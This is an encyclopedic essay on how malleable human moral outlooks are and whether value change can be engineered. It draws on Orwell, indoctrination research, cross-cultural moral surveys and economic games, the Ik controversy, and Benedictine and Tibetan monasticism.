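# How malleable human moral outlooks are, and whether value change can be engineered

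## The argument from moral diversity, and what it has to show

A moral outlook is the whole set of values, norms and moral judgements that a person or group holds, and people have lived by very different ones. Christian and Buddhist monks have given up property, sex and family because they thought a life without them was better. Many Germans of the 1930s and 1940s treated the supposed purity of a race as worth killing for. Liberal individualists hold that each person should choose how to live, so long as others can do the same. Anthropologists, psychologists, political scientists, economists and philosophers have studied how far such outlooks vary, how they change, and whether a government, church or movement can deliberately make lasting changes to them.

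The interwar dictatorships gave the question its modern form. In January 1939 George Orwell reviewed *Russia under Soviet Rule*, by the former tsarist diplomat Nicolas de Basily, for the *New English Weekly*. Orwell argued that earlier tyrannies had fallen, or at least met resistance, because human beings wanted liberty, but he was not sure they would always want it. He suggested that, just as breeders had produced cows without horns, a state with radio, press censorship, uniform schooling and a secret police might produce people without the wish for liberty. He did not claim that any state had yet done so.

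De Basily's book was mostly about other things. A reviewer for The Spectator (1938) called its charges against Soviet rule familiar: real wages were very low, the masses were worse off than before 1914, above all in the countryside, and peasants had to sell their produce for very little. People might have put up with this because they were afraid, because they believed things were worse abroad, or because they had stopped minding. Only the last group would resemble Orwell's cows. In the same month, in his review of Bertrand Russell's *Power* (1939), Orwell wrote that naked force ruled almost everywhere and probably always had. He thought the lack of a liberal intelligentsia was new, as was the widespread worship of bullies. The claim about bullies concerns what people admire, which is much harder to observe than what they put up with.

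The comparison with cattle is also inexact. A breeder decides which animals mate, and the calves inherit hornlessness without further effort. Radio and schools work on people who already exist, and the children of convinced party members are born without convictions, so each generation has to be taught from the beginning. A state that killed or expelled its dissenters would come closer to breeding, but only to the extent that the wish for liberty is inherited.

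### Four claims inside one argument

Behind Orwell's worry stands a more general argument:

1. Human beings have sincerely held very different moral outlooks.
2. So human nature leaves values open.
3. So a planner with enough power could choose people's values.
4. So the planner could make the chosen values last.

Each "so" covers a gap. Anyone who accepts the whole argument has accepted four separate claims:

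- range: the outlooks that people have lived by differ greatly in their values;
- sincerity: the people who lived by those outlooks really held them;
- control: someone can bring about a particular outlook on purpose;
- durability: the outlook persists once it is in place.

People can display a wide range of moral outlooks without sincerely holding them, if they merely act out whatever the local authorities demand. Sincere differences can arise without anyone controlling them, as when customs develop over centuries. A planner can also succeed in changing people's values for ten years and then see the change vanish. Many old traditions had no designer, so the great age of a moral tradition is no evidence that anyone could manufacture one.

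### Range and sincerity

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting for its own sake. A belief about how to get that thing is not a value, though it can change conduct just as much. In 1348 and 1349, townspeople in the Rhineland killed Jews whom they accused of spreading plague by poisoning wells. Some of the killers wanted to keep their families alive, as nearly everyone does, but were wrong about the danger. Others already hated Jews, or owed them money. A historian cannot tell from the killings alone how much of the difference between those townspeople and their descendants is a difference in values.

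Norms cause a similar problem, because different norms can express the same value. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, whether or not each privately agrees with it. Mourners have traditionally worn white in China and black in much of Europe, in both places to show respect for the dead. An observer who counts customs will therefore find more variety than one who asks what the customs are for. The same act can also hide different values, since one person may give to a beggar out of pity and another to earn merit in the next life.

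Even if the variety in values is real, it does not follow that each person could have ended up anywhere within it. Plasticity is the range of moral outlooks that human beings can acquire under some upbringing or other. If people inherit different temperaments, a population can contain monks and stormtroopers even though few of the monks could have become stormtroopers. History also shows only the minimum range, since nobody has tried every upbringing. The torturer in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* declares men "infinitely malleable". Barash and Barash (2004) reply in *Biology, Culture, and Persistent Literary Dystopias* that people are immensely malleable, probably more so than any other species, but not infinitely. That limit may not stop a planner, who only needs people to be able to acquire the one outlook he has in mind.

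People hold a moral outlook sincerely when they have internalised it, meaning that they have come to hold it as their own and it guides their conduct when nobody is watching. Compliance is acting or speaking as an outlook demands without holding it. Some Spanish Jews who accepted baptism under threat in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries went on keeping Jewish rites at home. A visitor who judged by attendance at Mass would have taken them for Catholics. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misreport their real views in public because of social or political pressure. Where this is common, even the participants can misjudge how many of their neighbours believe what they profess.

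A ruler may not care whether people have changed their values or are only complying while the pressure lasts. The difference matters to the argument because people who only comply have kept their old values and may act on them as soon as they safely can. But compliance can lead to belief in the next generation, since children who see their parents conform every day and never hear their private doubts may grow up believing.

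### Control and durability

Value drift, the gradual change of values away from an earlier standard, often happens without anyone planning it. Sweden kept a state church until 2000 and taught Lutheran doctrine in its schools for generations, yet over the same period Swedes became one of the least religious peoples in the world. The church had not planned this change, which was large and appears to have been sincere.

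Value change is engineered only if someone plans it and brings it about in roughly the intended direction. If a government announces that it will create a "new man" and young people then develop new attitudes, this doesn't yet show that the government caused them, because they might have come from city life, a war or higher wages. Even if the government did cause the change, attitudes might have moved in the opposite direction from the plan, which would show influence without control.

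Selection can look almost exactly like control. When people already inclined to an outlook are the ones who join or stay in a group, the group seems to have changed them. Suppose every monk who has lived in a monastery for twenty years loves silence. The monastery's rule may have taught them to love it, or talkative men may never have applied or may have left in the first winter. To tell which, one would have to know what the novices were like when they arrived and what happened to those who left, not just what the remaining monks are like.

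Malleability, as distinct from plasticity, is how far outside influence can change the outlook of people who already have one. Language shows that people can be highly plastic in childhood but only modestly malleable as adults. An infant can learn any human language, so a baby born in Seoul and raised from the first months by a family in Lyon will speak French as the neighbours' children do. People who emigrate at forty will probably learn the new language too, with an accent, but they rarely lose the old one or come to speak the new one as natives.

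Planners have had a hard time with language as well. L. L. Zamenhof published Esperanto in 1887, and it still has enthusiasts in many countries, but no country has adopted it as its main language. Modern Hebrew is the great exception. From the late nineteenth century, activists and teachers in Palestine turned a language of prayer and scholarship into one that children spoke in daily life. They had a revered literature, schools, and immigrants who shared no other language. Such planned change is rare and difficult, but this one lasted with little further effort, because once there were enough native speakers, parents passed Hebrew on without any campaign to make them do it.

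The comparison with language is not evidence about morals. A person can learn a second language and keep the first, while someone who comes to rank obedience above liberty has to give something up. People also argue about morality and sometimes change their minds as a result, which doesn't happen with a mother tongue. The comparison shows only that we can't assume a trait can be controlled because it is malleable.

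Durability can be tested only over a stated time scale. In increasing order of strength, an outlook may outlast the campaign that produced it, last for the rest of a person's life, or pass to children who were never exposed to the campaign. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which the values that guide a society stop changing for a very long time. A planner who can renew the teaching in every generation might not need values that persist by themselves, but would need successors who still wanted to teach them, and the successors' own values can drift.

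### What counts as indoctrination

Much of the debate about control concerns indoctrination, a word whose meaning has changed and is still disputed. In the late nineteenth century it was a synonym for education. According to Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues, in *Varieties of Indoctrination*, it took on a negative sense close to propaganda and brainwashing after the First World War, and the dictatorships that followed strengthened the association. Among the political scientists they review, Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent treat indoctrination as a nonviolent way for a state to induce compliance. Paglayan means teaching young children to accept the status quo and respect the state and its laws. Brandenberger means spreading one coherent set of principles at the expense of its rivals, and Lott means control over the information that citizens receive.

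Neundorf and colleagues propose a single definition to replace these. They define indoctrination as a deliberate, regime-led process of socialising "ideal-type" citizens, who support the regime's values, principles and norms and therefore comply voluntarily and stay loyal in a crisis. The regime may be a democracy, whose ideal citizen takes part in politics, tolerates disagreement and can hold rulers to account, whereas autocracies tend to want loyalty, unity and uncritical acceptance. Schools reach whole cohorts (people born in the same years) while they are young, so in the terms used above they exploit plasticity. The media work mainly on adults, reinforcing what the schools began, so they have to rely on malleability.

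The definition covers what a regime does and leaves open whether it works. Neundorf and colleagues deliberately separate the two, and note that researchers have seldom tested effectiveness, mainly because they lacked comparable data. Their own dataset, V-Indoc, records practices in 160 countries since 1945. A government may announce an education reform and never pass it, or pass it and fail to carry it out. Even a reform that reaches the school depends on teachers, which is why the same researchers count control over teachers, along with a coherent doctrine and curriculum time for political education, among the things that give a regime the potential to indoctrinate. Pupils may also learn a different lesson from the one intended. By this account, citizens learn which beliefs and behaviour to display in public, so a school can produce pupils who only display the beliefs as well as pupils who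 hold them, and it would be hard for an observer to tell the two groups apart.

Philosophers of education have mostly wanted to know what makes indoctrination wrong, and they have offered four rival criteria:

- method: the teacher gets pupils to believe by means that go around their reasoning, such as drill, intimidation or the suppression of objections;
- content: the teacher presents doctrines that are open to reasonable dispute, typically in religion, politics or morals, as settled truth;
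- intention: the teacher aims at belief that no later evidence or argument will shake;
- outcome: the pupils end up closed-minded, holding the belief without regard to evidence.

In 1964 John Wilson argued that indoctrination should be identified by the content taught. R. M. Hare replied that the aim mattered more, and that teachers begin to indoctrinate when they try to stop children from learning to think for themselves about moral questions. Both criteria have awkward cases, as do those based on method or outcome. Under a method test, drilling small children in multiplication tables would count as indoctrination unless there were some exception for their age. Under a content test, browbeating a class into accepting true chemistry would not count. If only intention counts, an earnest teacher who welcomes questions in principle but turns out dogmatists year after year has not indoctrinated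 them. Under an outcome test, a ministry that tries for decades to fix a creed in children's heads, and fails, would not have indoctrinated anyone.

The outcome test is the worst choice for a study of whether values can be engineered, because it makes success part of the definition of indoctrination. Here, indoctrination will mean sustained teaching intended to fix an outlook in people by bypassing or disabling their criticism of it. This defines indoctrination by intention and method, and leaves its success as an empirical question. The definition is narrower than the political scientists' because it excludes a democracy that teaches tolerance by open argument and lets pupils argue back, which Neundorf and colleagues count as indoctrinating. It is also wider, since it covers teaching by a sect or a parent as well as by a state.

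### Which evidence bears on which claim

Ethnography and cross-national surveys can establish range, and long fieldwork gives some check on sincerity. The histories of monastic orders, communes and sects bear on control, because founders often wrote down what they wanted, but it is hard to separate a community's effect on its members from the selection of who joined and stayed. People who lived under totalitarian governments, or whose captors tried to remake their beliefs in prison, can report the gap between what they said and what they thought, though their memories may be faulty and they may want to look good in hindsight. Natural experiments, in which a border or a change of law exposes some people to a programme but not others much like them, give a better test of control and, where researchers return decades later, of durability. Twin studies help to separate inherited differences from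 the effects of upbringing, which matters for how much of the range was ever open to one person. Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, track durability over a lifetime. Controlled experiments give the clearest evidence of control, but usually only for small changes over short periods. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how long a value would survive under stated assumptions about teaching, imitation and inheritance, but those assumptions need separate testing.

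## Ethnography and cross-cultural surveys: how far moral systems differ

The best-known case for wide variation is still *Patterns of Culture* (1934), in which the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict compared three peoples. In her account, the Zuñi of New Mexico prized moderation and distrusted anyone who sought power. The Kwakiutl of Canada's Pacific coast competed for rank by giving away or destroying property at feasts, to shame rivals who could not match them. The Dobuans, who live on islands off eastern New Guinea, expected sorcery from their neighbours and admired a man who prospered by cheating others. Benedict pictured all possible human purposes as a great arc, from which each culture picks a few segments. She also made a claim about plasticity, that most people are shaped by the culture they grow up in because what they are born with is so malleable.

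Later anthropologists found less contrast among the three peoples. Li An-che, who stayed with the Zuñi in the 1930s, saw ambition and struggles over leadership, and Helen Codere (1956) collected examples of Kwakiutl kindness and joking. For Dobu, Benedict relied on Reo Fortune, who had worked for some months mainly on an island with about forty inhabitants. These findings don't mean that the three peoples were alike. But *Patterns of Culture* describes their ideals, or perhaps their reputations, and doesn't show how many Zuñi privately disliked moderation.

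### Economic games and judgements of blame

In the late 1990s a group of anthropologists and economists led by Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, to compare how different peoples handled the same task. They published their first results in 2001. In the game, one player receives a sum of money, often a day's wage or more, and offers a share of it to an anonymous second player from the same community. If the second player accepts, each keeps his share. If he refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer above zero, and a purely selfish first player who knew this would offer as little as possible.

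No society fitted that prediction, but some came much closer than others. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 per cent on average and almost never refused a low offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58 per cent on average. University students in rich countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient in the giver's debt.

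Two features of a society's economy predicted its average offer: how much people gained by working with others outside the immediate family, and how much they bought and sold in markets. Together these accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between societies in the first analysis, though 15 societies is a small sample for fitting a model. A player's age, sex or wealth predicted very little. The pattern makes sense for the two extremes, since a whale hunt takes a large crew that divides the catch by strict rules, while a Machiguenga family can mostly provide for itself.

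However, an offer is an imperfect guide to values. A Lamalera player who hands over more than half may care about fairness, fear a refusal, or be following the rule for dividing a whale. The games also do not show whether trade makes people more generous to strangers or whether peoples who were already generous to strangers find it easier to trade.

Societies may also differ in how they assign blame. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) told short stories to people in eight traditional small-scale societies and two Western communities, one urban and one rural. Each story described a theft, a poisoning, an injury or a breach of a food taboo, either deliberate or not, and the listeners rated how bad the act was. The weight they gave to intention varied widely between communities. On Yasawa, an island in Fiji, intention seemed to make no difference.

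The anthropologist Dan Sperber questioned these results in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016). The Yasawans had given much the same middling answer to every question, perhaps because they thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to do the task. Sperber also doubted that phrases like "bad person" and "on purpose" translate closely enough for the ratings to be compared as numbers. Barrett replied that some, much or all of the variation might indeed come from differences in how people interpreted the stories, and that he preferred to publish the data without inventing an explanation. The answers certainly varied, but the moral judgements behind them may have varied less. Barrett and colleagues had noted that some Pacific societies have norms against speculating about other people's reasons,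 so a Yasawan might recognise an accident perfectly well but think it improper to mention it.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, examined a similar puzzle in Madagascar. When Malagasy people discover incest, they seem to ignore intention. They expect catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, innocent people suffer punishment, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people reason easily about intention when they discuss other wrongs, and even incest itself. Astuti and Bloch concluded that people are thinking both about who is to blame and about what incest would mean for society, which troubles them more. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) points out that people everywhere, including Westerners, judge by visible acts and outcomes in some contexts. Societies could then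 differ in how many contexts they treat this way, which is a smaller difference than whether they care about intention at all.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

*Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) is a large attempt to find a common core despite this evidence of variety. It starts from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and uses game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven as good.

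To test it, they chose 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, to represent the world's cultural regions. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages and the work of a trained ethnographer who had stayed more than a year and knew the language. A search of this material yielded 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read them all and marked whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant.

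Curry and colleagues had 962 observations, 961 of them favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief feared nobody, although seven other passages described Chuukese respect for property. Curry and colleagues sided with David Hume, who thought that people had esteemed certain qualities in all nations and ages, over John Locke, who had claimed in 1690 that almost every moral principle is somewhere "slighted and condemned" by whole societies.

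The 99.9 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made an unfavourable observation unlikely. Before they discussed their differences, the coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For dividing disputed resources, kappa was 0.14, because the third coder had included sharing in general. The researchers found an average of 4.4 of the seven rules per society, and found more where the archive had more text, so many of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down. Still, the 60 ethnographic records apparently contain no example of a people that despised courage or family duty, and that counts against Locke.

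Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of English words and phrases associated with each rule ("cousinly", "give-and-take", "split the difference") and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had labelled as being about ethics. Rates differed only slightly between regions and between ways of making a living. The computer's classifications matched the earlier hand coding for about 80 per cent of paragraphs, but included many false positives. Of the 579 paragraphs it flagged as expressing family values, the human coders had marked only 110. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

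| Rule | Hand coding, 60 societies | Computer, same 60 | Computer, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (for the computer, also generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness in dividing | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the computer overestimates, but argue that it does so about equally for the new societies, which would make the 60 a fair guide to the rest. That seems reasonable, but a word count can show that a passage discusses a subject without showing how the society judges it, and the words were written by ethnographers, in English, for other scholars. When the researchers read some of the passages, they found awkward cases. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have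 no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. One writer on the Navajo reported that they insist on repaying every debt, and another that they recognise no moral obligation to reciprocate.

Both studies looked only for the seven rules that the theory had named. Curry and colleagues say that chastity, some forms of purity and the conduct that gods and ancestors expect still need explaining, and one might expect moral systems to differ most in these areas. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead starts from traditional lists of acts that incur divine punishment and derives its categories from them, on the grounds that existing theories may not cover the full range of non-Western concerns.

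### Ranking, and who is owed what

Two societies can value the same seven things and still live very differently because they rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could code only whether a rule was present, but their impression from the reading was that rankings did vary. Some societies put family before group, while others did the reverse. Revenge, which they count as a form of reciprocity, was an overwhelming duty in some places but gave way to the peace of the group in others. Attitudes to revenge also varied in earlier tallies that they cite, where 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it and 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a kin group as legitimate, including 38 that made it a moral imperative. Alfano and colleagues quote a passage in which a Montenegrin clan that kept up a feud earned deep respect from neighbours who badly wanted the feud to stop.

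The psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) measured rankings directly and found more agreement than this would suggest. They used questionnaires on which people rated how important different values were as guiding principles in their lives. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and samples of schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 per cent of the samples, the order correlated at 0.8 or more with the worldwide average order.

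This evidence is limited, partly because teachers and students have had more schooling than most of their compatriots. A villager in Lamalera would have been unlikely to fill in the form. The questions are also abstract. Nearly everyone will rate helpfulness above power on a questionnaire, including people who would disagree bitterly about whether a daughter should obey her father's choice of husband. A correlation of 0.8 also allows some values to change places in the ranking, which might be enough to matter in a conflict.

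*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three versions of the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one life to save several. The same broad pattern of preferences appeared in every country, but its strength varied substantially.

A list of shared rules also leaves open who benefits from them. The coders of the 60 societies counted a rule against theft even if it protected only members of the group. Among the Bedouin, according to a passage in Alfano and colleagues, stealing an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". Sperber quotes a similar observation about Yasawa, where villagers find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people in the village. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*,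 found that people tend to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago.

So the common core rules out much less than it might seem to. An SS officer could be a devoted father, a loyal comrade, brave, obedient and scrupulous about his fellow Germans' property, and so satisfy nearly the whole list. A planner who wanted to produce such men would need to change how people ranked the rules and whom they thought the rules protected, but he would not need to abolish any universal rule. The evidence suggests that human societies vary in both the ranking and who is protected.

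### Values in motion

Ethnographies mostly describe a people at one moment, but the World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to national samples since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used it in *Worldwide divergence of values* to test whether countries' values are growing more alike. They took 40 questions that appeared in every wave, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how widely the country averages were spread. Across 76 countries and about 406,000 respondents, the spread increased on 27 of the questions between 1981 and 2022.

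Countries diverged most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. The spread of national averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When first surveyed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis thought obedience important; in the latest wave, 18 and 49 per cent did. On divorce, the Australian average rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while the Pakistani average rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

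Countries can diverge in this sense while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. This helps reconcile the result with an earlier comparison of 18 countries, mentioned by Jackson and Medvedev, in which researchers reported a general shift towards traits typical of rich Western countries. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not change significantly after that. Neighbouring countries have meanwhile become more alike.

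Rich countries in Europe had more distinctive values than poor ones, but the researchers found no such relationship in Asia or Africa. They mention possible causes including religion, decolonisation and governments that promote a national identity, but say they do not know how far political elites encouraged the divergence.

The speed of change is perhaps the most informative finding on how malleable moral outlooks are. Australian opinion on divorce moved a long way in forty years, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Each round of the survey uses different respondents, though, so it can't show whether individual Australians changed their minds or a more permissive generation replaced a stricter one. Respondents may also say what they think is safe, particularly about homosexuality in a country that punishes it. And some of the questions mix values with factual beliefs, since a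 person may reject divorce because she thinks it harms children.

### Differences of value or differences of belief?

Several psychologists and philosophers have argued that this kind of mixture is very common. The psychologist Karl Duncker (1939) gave the example of lending at interest, which the medieval church condemned and modern societies allow. Medieval borrowers were typically poor people trying to survive, so the lender profited from their distress, whereas modern borrowers typically invest the money and share the gain with the lender. Duncker thought that people in the two periods were judging different acts under the same name, and might well have agreed about each of them.

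Solomon Asch, in his textbook *Social Psychology* (1952), discussed a society in which children kill their parents before they grow old. Asch supposed that people there believe in an afterlife in which everyone keeps for ever the state of health in which they died. Spelled out, the reasoning would go:

1. Children should do what is best for their parents in the long run.
2. The dead live on for ever in the bodies they had when they died.
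3. So a parent who dies vigorous will always be vigorous, and one who dies crippled will always be crippled.
4. So a loving child should kill a parent before infirmity sets in.

People who nurse their parents until they die also accept the first step. They reject the second, which is a belief about what happens after death. The example has some historical basis. Charles Wilkes, who commanded an American naval expedition to Fiji in 1840, reported that Fijians strangled ageing parents, often at the parents' own request, and gave a belief of this kind as a reason.

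A stated belief about the afterlife may be an excuse for killing parents. If the belief really drives the killing, we would expect parents to ask to be killed, children to grieve, and the custom to end when people lose the belief. If children tended to kill the parents who were most trouble to feed, the belief would look like a cover. Fijians gave up the custom as they became Christians, but the missionaries also taught that killing was a sin, so we can't tell whether the custom ended because Fijians lost the old belief or because they accepted the new teaching.

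A Catholic might somehow become convinced of step 2 but still believe that nobody may kill an innocent person for any reason. He would refuse to strangle his mother, and would grieve that her arthritis would last forever. The Fijian son and the Catholic son both love their mothers and presumably disapprove of murder, but they rank the two concerns differently, so a smaller disagreement about values remains even when they agree about the afterlife.

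The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that did not stem from different factual beliefs. He lived among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, and reported in the 1950s that Hopi children played with captured birds in ways that broke the birds' legs or wings and often killed them, and that adults did not much mind. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or that animals were compensated after death, and found no such belief. He concluded, with some hesitation, that the Hopi and white Americans differed fundamentally in their attitudes towards animal suffering.

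Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that an outsider can hardly ever show that two peoples are judging the same act under the same description, and that talk of what "the Hopi" believe hides disagreement among Hopi. Her second point is sound, and it applies to Benedict too. But if an undiscovered belief can always explain an apparent difference in values, fieldwork could never establish a real difference or test the claim that people share their basic values. It seems better to judge each case separately. Brandt's is a fairly good candidate for a real difference, and the medieval ban on interest is a poor one.

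The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a popular version of the objection in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He suggested that the September 11 hijackers might have shared all his values. If he had believed that their form of Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising, he might have been prepared to sacrifice himself too. He also noted that Americans who say a country should look after only its own citizens still supported sending help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami, while those who say all people count equally almost never propose moving the budget for poor Americans' health care to clinics in Africa. Alexander inferred that nearly everyone is inclined, to some degree, both to favor compatriots and to help foreigners, and that people's stated principles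 exaggerate how much they differ. He acknowledged a few differences that no argument had shifted, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people, on which he disagreed with a former girlfriend who agreed with him about almost everything else.

*Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, a reply on another blog, Mistakes Were Made, goes further in attributing disagreements to factual beliefs rather than values. Before Donald Trump's strikes on Iran, one poll found 23 per cent of Republicans in favour of attacking, while another found only 27 per cent opposed. The second poll's question was conditional on a fact about Iran, which the blogger takes to be that it was pursuing a bomb. On this reading, most Republicans agreed about what they wanted but were unsure of the facts. The blogger also sees a difficulty with his own position, because people often refuse to revise a factual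 belief when they would lose friends or peace of mind by doing so, and a preference that strong begins to look like a value.

The hijackers' case has the same weakness. "God commands this" is a belief, but someone who acts on it also has to think that God's commands matter more than the lives of strangers, and plenty of devout people don't. Alexander's own follow-up, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, gives another reason for doubt. It suggests that rules of sexual purity may have begun as a rough protection against disease, and that some people then came to value purity for its own sake. Those people may understand antibiotics and still value it. A belief can therefore become a value that persists after the facts that supported it have changed.

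The observed variety in conduct still matters to a planner. If people differ mainly in their beliefs, he could change what they do by controlling what they hear, without changing their values. But this would be less secure than changing their values, since people might find out the truth.

### The Ik

Reports of the most extreme moralities deserve particular suspicion, as the case of the Ik shows. The British-American anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among this small people in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda in the mid-1960s. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he described parents who put their children out to fend for themselves at about age three, people who took food from the mouths of the old, and bystanders who laughed at others' suffering. He concluded that the Ik had discarded love and kindness as luxuries, and that the rest of humanity might do the same. He recommended that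 the Ugandan government scatter the Ik around the country in small groups so that their way of life would disappear, but the government did not do so.

The Ik were starving when Turnbull met them, and the linguist Bernd Heine found other problems with Turnbull's account. Heine worked among the Ik in the early 1980s and did not recognise them in Turnbull's book. He reported in a 1985 paper that Turnbull had known little of the language and that several of Turnbull's informants were not Ik. Turnbull had also taken the Ik for hunters cut off from their hunting grounds, when they were mainly farmers.

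Cathryn Townsend and colleagues returned to the question in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020). They accepted that much of the selfishness Turnbull saw may have been real, but found that people had gone back to sharing once they had enough to share. They also ran the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Ik players gave about as much as players elsewhere in the world. They gave more when the researchers linked the game to Ik ideas about helping the needy, or to the spirits that many Ik believe punish selfishness.

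## Case histories of ascetic orders, communes and sects

Unlike most moral outlooks that ethnographers describe, those of monasteries, sects and communes were usually designed by a founder, who decided what members should give up and how they should learn to live without it. If members really came to want the new life, that would be engineered value change on a small scale. The rival explanation is selection, meaning that the people who joined already wanted that life. Children are the best check on this explanation because they did not choose to join.

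### Benedict's monks

Benedict of Nursia wrote his rule for monks in Italy in the sixth century, and Benedictine houses still follow it. A monk gives up sex, property and most control over his time. He may not own even a pen, or accept a letter from his parents without the abbot's permission. He prays with the others eight times a day, obeys orders at once, speaks little and confesses his bad thoughts to the abbot.

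Benedict's Rule makes it hard to join a monastery. The monks leave an applicant knocking at the gate for four or five days. If he persists, he spends a year as a novice under an older monk, who tells him how hard the life will be. During that year the monks read him the whole rule three times, and he is free to leave. Then he promises to stay for life, gives away what he owns and puts on the monastery's clothes. The monks keep his old clothes in case he leaves.

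Benedict thought a monk would at first obey from fear of hell and eventually do the same things from habit and love, which is a fair description of compliance turning into internalisation. But the novitiate also screens out men who don't change this way, so the contentment of old monks doesn't prove that Benedict was right.

Benedict also accepted boys whose parents offered them for life. Nobody kept count of how they turned out, and the famous cases differ. Bede, whose relatives gave him to a Northumbrian monastery at seven, wrote in old age that he had always delighted in learning, teaching and writing. Gottschalk, a Saxon count's son whose family gave him to the abbey of Fulda, persuaded a synod in 829 to release him. His abbot appealed to the emperor, and Gottschalk spent the rest of his life as a monk in other monasteries.

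### Mass monasticism in Tibet

Tibetan parents gave sons to monasteries on a far larger scale. Estimates of the share of males who were monks before 1959 mostly lie between a tenth and a quarter, and a recent one for central Tibet is 18 per cent. In Thailand, also Buddhist, monks made up 1 or 2 per cent of males, and most served only for a time. The anthropologist Melvyn Goldstein writes in *A History of Modern Tibet, Volume 4* that parents placed the overwhelming majority of monks between the ages of about seven and twelve, for life, without much regard to their personality or wishes. The Tibetologist Berthe Jansen questions whether monasteries were open to everyone, but turning away boys of low birth would not have selected the boys best suited to celibacy.

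Selection by temperament can therefore hardly explain Tibetan monasticism, since very large numbers of ordinary boys grew up to live as monks. It is less clear how many of them held monastic values. The vows cover only what a monk does and says. The big monasteries required little study of most monks and tolerated the *dobdob*, a class of monks known for brawling. A monk could leave, but he had usually lost any claim to his family's land and would have had to find a living.

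The practice of sending sons to monasteries also survived a long interruption. The Chinese government closed the monasteries in one Tibetan district of Gansu province in 1958. Parents began sending sons again soon after the monasteries reopened around 1980.

### What the family gains

In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022), Micheletti, Ge and colleagues used data from that district to ask whether celibacy might benefit a monk's relatives. They surveyed 530 households with a total of 268 living monks. Eldest sons usually inherited, and younger sons were more likely to enter the monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, probably because they had less competition for the family's wealth.

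Their model compares the number of children a celibate son forgoes, c, with the number of extra children his brothers have as a result, b. Parents are equally related to all their sons, so they have more grandchildren whenever b is greater than c. A boy is only half as closely related to a full brother as to himself, so in the simplest case, where men move away before they compete for wives, celibacy benefits him genetically only if b is more than twice c. When b is between c and 2c, making him a monk serves his parents' genetic interests but not his own. The model therefore predicts that monks will be common only where parents decide whether a son becomes one.

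von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that a gain of 1.75 is too small. If a layman has one child on average, two lay sons will produce two grandchildren, while a monk and his luckier brother will produce 1.75. Only families with three or more sons would come out ahead, and the government allowed at most three children.

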